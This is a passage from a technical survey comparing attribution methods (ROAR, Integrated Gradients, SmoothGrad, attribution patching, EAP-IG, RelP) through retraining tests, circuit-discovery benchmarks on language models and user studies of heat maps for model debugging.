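*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which is meant to deal with the unnatural inputs that removing pixels creates. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image in the dataset with grey, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network was trained on images with grey areas, so such images are no longer unlike its training data. If accuracy still drops, the removed pixels must have carried information about the label.

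In results published in 2019, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Cai and colleagues reproduced this for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on three small image collections. They then reversed the test by retraining on only the top-ranked pixels. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy in per cent after 90% of the pixels were removed in each test.

| Data | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
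|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Remove top pixels (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Keep top pixels (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Remove | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | Remove | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 | Keep | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

When the researchers removed the top pixels, every method did worse than random on every dataset. IG came last on the digits, where a network still classified 97% of them correctly without the 90% of pixels that IG ranked highest. When the researchers kept the top pixels instead, IG came first each time, though its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

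Cai and colleagues trace the reversal largely to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so features that count against the correct label remain and can still reveal it. Suppose a collar appears in 80 of 100 dog photographs and 40 of 100 cat photographs. A network treats it as evidence for "dog", so it gets a positive score in the dog photographs and a negative score in the cat photographs. ROAR erases the collar from the dog photographs and leaves it in the cat photographs. Before the removal, an animal with a collar was a cat one time in three. Afterwards it is always a cat. The attribution was correct, but the retrained network can learn the pattern that the removal created.

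Features that support the correct label can even get negative attributions. Suppose two labels have equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 50%. If a feature adds 0.5 to the correct label's raw score and 1 to the other's, the correct label's probability drops to 38%. The feature's attribution is then positive for the correct label's raw score but negative for its probability.

Some of the earlier success of squared attributions in ROAR may have come from avoiding this leak. Squaring removes the sign, so large negative scores move to the top of the ranking and ROAR erases them too. Cai and colleagues point out that the original benchmark compared these unsigned scores with signed ones.

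### What the corrected test leaves open

Keeping the top pixels avoids the leak, but it doesn't show that IG came first because of its path. Cai and colleagues filled the removed pixels with IG's own baseline value, which favors IG. If that value is black, IG gives a digit's black background a score of zero, so its top pixels all lie on the white strokes. The plain gradient may include black pixels in its top 10%, and these look the same whether the test keeps or removes them. Gradient × input would also avoid choosing those pixels, with one backward pass, but Cai and colleagues tested it only on ImageNet.

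They also judged the tests partly by whether the ranking matched what they expected from theory, with IG above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the gradient. Using that ranking as evidence for IG would therefore be circular. Their argument about negative scores doesn't depend on this expectation and is more convincing.

Retraining tests are also limited for debugging because they measure what the data contain, not what the original network used. Suppose a network diagnoses X-rays from a hospital's tag and ignores the lungs. A correct map highlights the tag. If ROAR erases the tag, the new network can learn from the lungs, so accuracy stays high and the map appears to have failed. If a test instead keeps only the top pixels, a wrong map that highlights the lungs can do well, because a new network can learn from them even though the original didn't.

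Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by freezing the original network and retraining only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the labels. If the frozen layers ignore the lungs, the last layer can learn little from the lungs. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is also about 100 times faster than full retraining. On STL-10, a network given only the 10% of pixels that IG ranked highest reached 36% accuracy, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad, 19% for the gradient and 15% for random pixels.

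They added a version of the removal test that ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. IG did best on the digits, where accuracy fell to 11%, compared with 33% for random removal. But on CIFAR-10, none of the three methods beat random removal at the 90% level. So IG's advantage depends on the data, even in the corrected tests.

The results also depend on the network. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, methods with an explicit baseline generally did better than those without one, and gradient × input improved on the plain gradient. On Swin, an image transformer, IG was almost indistinguishable from random and did about as well as gradient × input. Averaging IG over noisy points restored its performance.

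Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that most of the path may lie where the output has saturated, so that evenly spaced steps mostly sample flat regions. This would be a numerical error that the completeness check could detect. The other is that opposing effects cancel along the straight line. Their example is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, where IG gives both features zero although changing either one alone would change the output. They propose averaging over several paths, but this doesn't help in their example. Raising $x_1$ first gives scores of 1 and −1, and raising $x_2$ first gives −1 and 1, so the average is again zero. The numerical explanation therefore seems more promising, though it would need testing.

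### Why the rankings disagree

Myana and colleagues compared IG with SmoothGrad on six ImageNet networks, and their pixel-removal results were the opposite of those in *Playing the Network Backward*. When they removed pixels from ViT-Base's input, the network's confidence averaged 0.65 in IG's order and 0.80 in SmoothGrad's (lower is better). When they revealed pixels instead, IG scored 0.54 and SmoothGrad 0.37 (higher is better). IG won both tests on all six networks, but SmoothGrad had the higher intersection over union with the object on all six, including 0.115 against 0.054 on ViT-Base.

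The two papers' setups differ. Myana and colleagues ran IG with 200 steps and SmoothGrad with 10% noise, while the other paper used 100 steps and 20% noise on its transformer. One paper tracked the network's confidence, and the other tracked the raw score.

The treatment of signs may matter more. *Playing the Network Backward* ranks pixels by absolute value. If Myana and colleagues kept the signs, SmoothGrad would be at a disadvantage, because a gradient's sign is a poor guide to whether a pixel supports the label. Hesse and colleagues' tests on the bias-free AlexNet fit this explanation, since IG did far better than the plain gradient when signs were kept and slightly worse when they were removed.

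The choice between these tests depends on what the map is for. Absolute values are enough to find regions that the network responds to, and the results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 suggest that DeepLIFT can do this at least as well as IG. Finding which pixels pushed the network towards a wrong label requires the signs, and the plain gradient is a poor choice for this.

The localisation results should count least when choosing a method for debugging. A map can highlight the object simply because it copies the object's shape from the image. *Playing the Network Backward* gave every convolutional and linear layer of ResNet-50 random weights and found that IG's pixel ranking still had a correlation of 0.28 with the original ranking, and DeepLIFT's had 0.22. So some of what these maps highlight doesn't depend on what those layers learned.

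The axioms can't resolve the disagreement either. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that they constrain the rule for computing scores, but that experiments are needed to determine whether a particular path gives faithful scores. It uses removal, retraining and localisation tests together, which is sensible because they can fail in very different ways.

### Text models

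The same kinds of test work on text, with words or pieces of words in place of pixels. But removing a word can distort the input more than removing pixels does. Deleting "not" from "not bad at all" reverses the phrase's meaning, so the output may change because the review has become negative rather than because evidence for a positive label is gone. Replacing the word with a neutral filler avoids joining the remaining words together, but the filler may not have appeared in the network's training data. Localisation tests require people to mark the words that justify the label, and the network may have used different words.

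The image rankings are a poor guide to text. DeepLIFT beat IG on ResNet-50 but did much worse than IG on film reviews in the backdoor tests by He and colleagues. The film-review model was an LSTM, so that result doesn't carry over directly to transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves open whether its findings apply beyond images.

An engineer can run a removal test on their own text classifier. With 100 reviews, three attribution methods and a random order, deleting 10%, 20% and 30% of the words takes 1,200 forward passes, plus 100 for the intact reviews. The random order is essential because deleting any words can lower the score. In the code example from He and colleagues, deleting random words lowered it more than deleting the words ranked highest by gradient. Without the random order, the gradient method would have looked successful.

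## Tests inside language models

To find which part of a language model produces a behaviour, researchers can change one internal component, rerun the model and record how the output changes. A gradient-based score for that component estimates this change, so they can check the score against the measurement instead of relying on substitute tests, as image benchmarks do. The measurement takes a separate run for every component, and a model can have hundreds of thousands of them, so an estimate that takes less compute is useful.

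### Swapping one activation

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each word separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. An edge is a connection from one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use, has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total but 32,491 edges, mostly because each head has three separate inputs and every earlier component connects to all three.

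Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input. For example, a model should complete the clean prompt "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The metric is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that, for GPT-2 small on prompts of this kind, the metric averages 3.80 on the clean version and 0.03 on the corrupted one. To test an attention head, researchers run the clean prompt but replace that head's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the metric drops from 3.8 to 2.8, the head's effect is −1.

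The corrupted prompt also provides a baseline, which Apollo Research had found no principled way to choose. The replacement value is one the model computes on a very similar input, unlike a grey square in a photograph. The choice of corrupted prompt still matters because it determines what is being tested. Changing "John" to "Sally" tests how the model detects a repeated name, but would reveal little about how it predicts that a person's name should come next.

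### Estimating every effect at once

Let $L(e)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation, with $e$ its value on the clean prompt and $e'$ its value on the corrupted one. Activation patching measures $L(e') - L(e)$. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces this difference with the first term of its Taylor series:

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot \nabla L(e).$$

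A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives $e'$ for every component, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $e$. One backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. After these three passes, computing each score takes only a dot product.

The same passes are enough for the edges. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z_u' - z_u$, the difference between $u$'s two outputs. The estimated effect is

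$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. This version is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

Attribution patching uses the same formula as gradient × input with a baseline, except for the sign. Gradient × (input − baseline) estimates how much the output rises from the baseline to the input, and attribution patching estimates the change in the other direction. Hanna and colleagues call the two formulas "essentially identical". Attribution patching therefore has the same weakness, because it extends the slope at one point over the whole distance. For example, if moving an activation a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its corrupted value changes the metric by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$, the slope at the start is 2. Attribution patching then estimates a change of 2, but the true change at $\lambda = 1$ is 1.

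### Poor estimates, good circuits

The first tests gave results that seem hard to reconcile. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used EAP to look for circuits, the sets of components and edges that carry out a task. They chose three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out: the task with the names, predicting an end year later than a start year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They ranked the edges by the size of their scores, kept the top $k$ for every possible $k$, and counted how many of those edges were in the known circuit and how many were not.

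By this measure, EAP did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and worse on the third. ACDC is an automated procedure that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. However, EAP's scores were poor estimates of the patching effects. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects only on the documentation task, where the $R^2$ was 0.27 (a correlation of 0.52).

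Both results can hold because finding a circuit only requires separating the edges that matter from the ones that don't. Suppose a model has eight edges, three of which form the circuit. Their true effects are 2, 3 and 6, their estimated effects are 6, 3 and 2, and the other five edges have zero for both. The three edges with the largest estimates are the circuit, although they are ranked in reverse order. The $R^2$ is 0.28, almost the same as in the experiment. In a real model most edges have very little effect, so a method can get the large effects badly wrong and still pick out the right edges.

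Syed and colleagues' claim that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are is doubtful. They based it on the slope of a line fitted through the scores, which was 0.531. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation was 0.52, so the ratio was about 1.02. The estimates were therefore no larger overall than the measured effects, and the scatter alone would produce a slope near ½. Attribution patching did overestimate a handful of outlying edges, where the metric's curve flattened on the way to the corrupted value, as in the example $2\lambda - \lambda^2$.

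A match with a known circuit is also weaker evidence than it seems. People found the reference circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these are imperfect. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known circuit for the names task. On its own, this circuit recovered none of the model's behaviour on the task, while the equivalent circuit for the years task recovered 51%.

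### Gradients that vanish

Attribution patching fails completely when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from those of the unpatched model. This metric is popular because it works for any task. It is zero without a patch and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the clean prompt. The gradient there is zero for every component, and so is every score. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific metrics, but saturation can still produce a gradient near zero for an individual component that matters.

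Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from IG. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, and averages the gradients:

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

With $m = 1$, the only blend is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. Suppose the divergence grows as $\lambda^2$ when an activation moves towards its corrupted value in step with the blend. EAP then gives zero, because the slope at the clean prompt is zero. With $m = 5$, the method samples the slope at $\lambda = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2$ and 0 and gets an average of 0.8, reasonably close to the true effect of 1.

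EAP-IG lacks IG's completeness. It moves the embeddings in a straight line, but the activations deeper in the network generally don't follow one, and the formula still multiplies their average gradient by the difference between their end points. A variant moves a layer's activations in a straight line instead, which takes a separate set of passes for each layer. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower variant worked about as well as their EAP-IG.

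They compared the methods by faithfulness, which for a circuit means how much of the model's behaviour survives when every edge outside it is corrupted. If $b$ is the metric for the whole model on clean prompts, $b'$ the metric on corrupted prompts and $c$ the metric for the circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

On the names task, a circuit that keeps the metric at 2.29 has a faithfulness of $(2.29 - 0.03)/(3.80 - 0.03) = 0.6$.

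That is roughly where both EAP and EAP-IG stopped improving on this task in GPT-2 small, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8. The two gradient methods were also close on a test of gender stereotypes. EAP-IG did better on the other four tasks. Its lead was about 0.1 for small circuits on the task with years, and at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On naming a word's category, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, when EAP was only halfway there.

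EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first layer's MLP block, and without that edge the rest of the circuit receives little useful information. Every other method, including EAP-IG, gave this edge a high score.

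The gain came from a small number of important edges. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than EAP's. EAP-IG's ranking was closer to the exact one only among roughly the top 50 edges. EAP's was closer over all the edges, but this matters little because most edges have little effect.

EAP-IG with five steps needs five forward and five backward passes, plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompt, for a total of 11, compared with three for EAP. Three steps gave similar faithfulness, whereas IG usually needs far more on input features. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image, and that a circuit search may not need an accurate integral.

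A version that takes even less compute did nearly as well. It averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, which takes four passes in total, and EAP-IG with five steps beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit of IG's path therefore came from including the gradient at its other end. For $\lambda^2$, the average of the two gradients is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, the exact effect.

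### A benchmark on larger models

In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size. The score is the area between this curve and the ideal value of 1, so zero is best. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The table also includes a version of EAP that uses a component's average activation as the baseline instead of its activation on the corrupted prompt.

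| Task | Model | EAP, average activation | EAP, corrupted prompt | EAP-IG, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Names | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
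| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues correctly conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average, but the margin is small (0.068 versus 0.075) and comes from one result, the names task on Qwen-2.5. Without that result, EAP would be slightly ahead. Of the 11 comparisons, EAP-IG wins four, EAP wins three, and four are ties. EAP-IG's advantage on GPT-2 small therefore doesn't carry over reliably to larger models or harder tasks.

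The baseline made a much larger difference. With average activations as the baseline, EAP's mean score rises to 0.19, and the score in every row is worse than with the corrupted prompt. The benchmark tests circuits by inserting activations from corrupted prompts, which favours a method that uses the same activations. Even so, an engineer with limited time would do better to write a good corrupted prompt than to add gradient steps.

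Averaging gradients helped more consistently when the methods scored whole components instead of edges. It improved the result in 10 of the 11 cases, for example from 0.38 to 0.27 on GPT-2 small. Circuits made of whole components still performed much worse than circuits made of edges, because including one component brings in all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did not always score best. On the names task, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, far behind both EAP and EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, much like the planted faults in image classifiers, and measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71 and exact patching 0.28.

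Exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, which may explain part of this. Patching also tests each edge alone, so it can miss redundant edges, just as erasing one watermark at a time can miss redundant watermarks. An estimate can therefore agree perfectly with patching and still lead to a poor circuit, and a low correlation with patching doesn't always mean the estimate is at fault.

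### One better backward pass

EAP-IG improves the estimate by computing more gradients. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which keeps attribution patching's three passes but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice, RelP holds normalisation divisors and activation gates constant in the backward pass, as LibraGrad does.

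They compared both estimates with exact patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. The table gives the correlations for five of the models. "Running total" means the residual stream, the sum that components read from and add to.

| Model | Running total: attribution | Running total: RelP | Attention: attribution | Attention: RelP | MLP: attribution | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
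| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons, across eight models and three kinds of component. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did very well. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than random numbers, while RelP was almost exact up to scale. Correlation ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still score 1. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching did especially badly on the first MLP block, the same block whose incoming edge EAP had missed on subject–verb agreement.

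RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, at 0.55 to 0.62. One model can't establish a trend, but the near-perfect results on GPT-2 may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

This experiment didn't include IG. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with 10-step IG only on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They scored both single neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful, though RelP's were somewhat better when made of neurons. This makes RelP a serious alternative to IG for finding circuits, and it needs only a fraction of the passes. So far, though, the evidence comes mainly from its inventors and from two simple tasks.

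Like other methods that change the backward pass, RelP needs rules suited to each architecture. Qwen2 and Gemma2, for example, needed an extra rule for layers that multiply two signals.

### When two good methods disagree

Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that EAP-IG and RelP rank components differently, although the rankings should be similar if both methods approximate patching well. They ran both methods on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

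For each task, they also formed a circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which for two circuits of 100 components each would mean about 37 in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

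Li and Subramani knocked out these circuits by setting their activations to zero. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost from knocking out its own circuit with the accuracy lost from knocking out other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, knocking out the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points, which is better but still small. The circuits shared many MLP blocks that seem to matter for nearly everything. In one Gemma 2 model, 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks.

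Unlike whole components, a task's own neurons mattered far more to it than other tasks' neurons did, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for whole components. Disabling the top components to remove an unwanted behaviour could therefore damage many other behaviours, while disabling the top neurons from a few examples might leave the behaviour intact on others. EAP-IG had both problems, so averaging more gradients does not solve either.

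Part of the disagreement between studies may come from the corrupted prompts, since different corruptions of the same task can lead to different circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts in *Beyond Patching*. They write several paraphrases of each prompt and average the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over the paraphrases. They then look for directions that these average gradients share across prompts. A component scores highly if the gradients in its layer point in consistent directions and its own weights account for much of those shared directions.

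The method needs one backward pass for each paraphrase and uses plain gradients, without a baseline or path. Zhang and colleagues report that it did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better, on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Both models are very small by current standards, and nobody has yet compared the method with the others on models like those in *MIB*. It only ranks components, so its scores don't measure how much of the output each one accounts for.

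### Steps in a chain of reasoning

All of these tests concern a single predicted word. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used attribution on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, to find which steps the answer depends on. They treated each sentence as a step. To score an earlier step's influence on a later one, they summed the probabilities of the later step's words and took the size of that sum's gradient with respect to the earlier step's embeddings. One backward pass per later step scores all the steps before it.

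They then deleted steps, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened chain was still text the model could plausibly write. A good ranking should leave a shorter chain. The results below are for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

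| Ranking | Steps left |
|---|---|
| IG, 5 steps | 26.1% |
| Gradient | 27.8% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% |
| Random order | 30.0% |
| Another language model's judgement | 41.6% |

The three gradient-based methods also gave similar results on the other four models. Nikankin and colleagues kept the plain gradient for the rest of their work because IG was only slightly better and required much more computation. That was sensible for a study of this size. A chain from this model had about 43 steps to analyse on average, so the gradient took about 43 backward passes per problem and five-step IG took about 215.

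The result is weaker evidence that the three methods are equally accurate. The shares varied by about 14 percentage points from problem to problem, and only 121 problems remained for this model after filtering, so a difference of 1.7 points may well be chance. The random order also did almost as well as gradient × input. The procedure reruns the model after every deletion and reverses the harmful ones. These exact checks make the quality of the ranking matter less, so even a bad ranking produces a fairly short chain.

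### Rank everything, then patch the best

The same idea works for internal components. An engineer can rank them all with a gradient method and patch only the top candidates. Syed and colleagues recommended this in 2023 after finding that running ACDC on the edges EAP selected gave better circuits than EAP alone.

The table counts the passes for one pair of prompts on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, with 500 edges chosen for patching.

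| Procedure | Ranking | Patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every edge | none | 32,493 | 32,493 |
| EAP only | 3 | none | 3 |
| EAP, then patch 500 | 3 | 500 | 503 |
| EAP-IG, then patch 500 | 11 | 500 | 511 |

The count for patching every edge includes two passes to run the clean and corrupted prompts. Screening cuts the work by a factor of about 65. IG's averaging takes much more compute than a single gradient, but EAP-IG's eight extra passes add less than 2% to the total when 500 patches follow. There is therefore little reason to rank with plain EAP before patching.

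Screening is unnecessary when there are few components to patch. The smallest model in Li and Subramani's study has 234 heads and MLP blocks, and patching all of them takes 236 passes per pair of prompts. Screening becomes unavoidable at the level of neurons. The largest case has 350,208 neurons, and patching each one on 100 pairs would take 35 million forward passes. Ranking them with EAP-IG's method and patching only the top 1,000 would take about 101,000.

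Patching removes false positives, because an edge with a high score but no real effect fails the check. It doesn't catch an edge that the ranking wrongly puts near zero, since nobody patches that edge. On subject–verb agreement, an engineer who ranked edges with EAP and patched the top few hundred could confirm every effect correctly and still miss the edge into the first MLP block. Patching a random sample of the rejected edges helps little, because a sample of 300 from the remaining 31,991 has less than a 1% chance of including that edge.

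It is more useful to test the finished circuit by corrupting everything outside it. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit is missing something important. This test takes only one more run per prompt, though Hanna and colleagues found that such runs were the slowest part of their experiments on larger models. Restoring all the rejected edges into one component at a time can help locate what is missing. This takes 157 runs on GPT-2 small if the final output counts as a component. Another precaution is to add the top candidates from RelP's ranking, since its circuits overlap so little with EAP-IG's.

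A circuit can pass this test and still lack the components that work against the behaviour, because leaving them out raises the metric. Hanna and colleagues suspected that such components were missing from their best circuit for naming categories, which was more faithful than any they had built from exact patching. These opposing components may matter most to an engineer trying to find out why a model sometimes gives the wrong answer.

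## People using attributions, and faults found in practice

Planted-fault tests, benchmarks and patching experiments all evaluate attributions by calculation. In everyday debugging, a person looks at the attributions and decides whether something is wrong with the model. More accurate attributions are useful only if they help that person decide correctly.

### Is this model ready to sell?

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predicted breed and a heat map from the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

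The model was sound in one of the five conditions. In three others, its last layer was randomised, it was trained on random labels, or it had to classify breeds absent from its training data. In the fifth, it was trained on photographs in which each breed always appeared on its own background, such as Great Pyrenees on snow. The testers saw it classify photographs with the same backgrounds, so it presumably named most breeds correctly, and the testers could detect the fault only from the maps.

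| Ratings | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sound model, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Background model, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Background model, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Testers rated the sound model above the faulty one, which relied on backgrounds, by about 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 with SmoothGrad maps. With IG maps, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. For both models, ratings with IG differed significantly from ratings with the other two methods, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The gradient, which takes one backward pass, therefore did about as well as SmoothGrad and better than IG.

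This is surprising, because IG's maps had matched the background mask slightly better than the gradient's in the experiment with birds and dogs. One possible cause is IG's black baseline, which hides black objects. The ten breeds included Newfoundlands, most of which are black. A tester who saw a dark shape where the dog should be might well distrust a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues don't test this explanation, and another baseline or colour scheme could have changed the result.

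The testers rejected the models with the other three faults more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dogs, since people who can't judge the labels themselves, as with an unfamiliar kind of medical scan, might rely more on the maps. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps improved the decisions.

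Some of the published figures for the model trained on random labels must be wrong. SmoothGrad has a median rating of 2 and a mean of 1.31, but with no rating below 1, a median of 2 requires a mean of at least 1.5. Swapping the medians for SmoothGrad and IG would resolve this. The figures in the table above have no such conflict.

### Telling people what to look for

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group and recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only predictions. The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, on the same five-point scale.

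| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty model, which got a median rating of 3, compared with 4 when people saw only predictions. But even people who had been warned didn't reject the faulty model. The one-point difference is also weak evidence, because the warned control group rated the faulty model above the sound one.

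Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. With TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag, and the method finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them from other images. It then uses gradients to measure whether moving in that direction raises the score for a label. The result is a number for a named concept, which may be easier to act on than a bright patch on a heat map. Unlike Integrated Gradients, TCAV doesn't need gradients along a path, but the user has to think of the concept first.

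This study didn't show anyone IG, so the direct comparison between IG and a one-pass method comes from the 54 testers. Other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review suggest that accuracy isn't the main obstacle. Alqaraawi and others found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. Nguyen and others found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

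In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even when they could see its coefficients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so computing more gradients couldn't have improved the explanation.

### Two faults found with Integrated Gradients

Researchers have nevertheless used attributions to find real faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a published network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours normally affect its chemistry. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same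 type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically.

The plain gradient and gradient × input would probably have exposed this fault too, because both satisfy symmetry and so give interchangeable atoms equal scores. If the output had saturated, however, all the scores could have been near zero, and a tie between them would not have pointed to the fault. The tie might also have gone unnoticed with SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad adds different noise to each feature, and with 50 samples the scores would have been close but not identical.

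The second fault was in a network that reads a question and predicts what type of answer it needs, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of IG's scores agreed with rules that people had written by hand. The words "how many", for instance, counted towards a number as the answer type. But for a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, IG showed that the network used "charles" as a cue for a yes/no answer. Presumably the name had appeared in too many yes/no questions in the training data.

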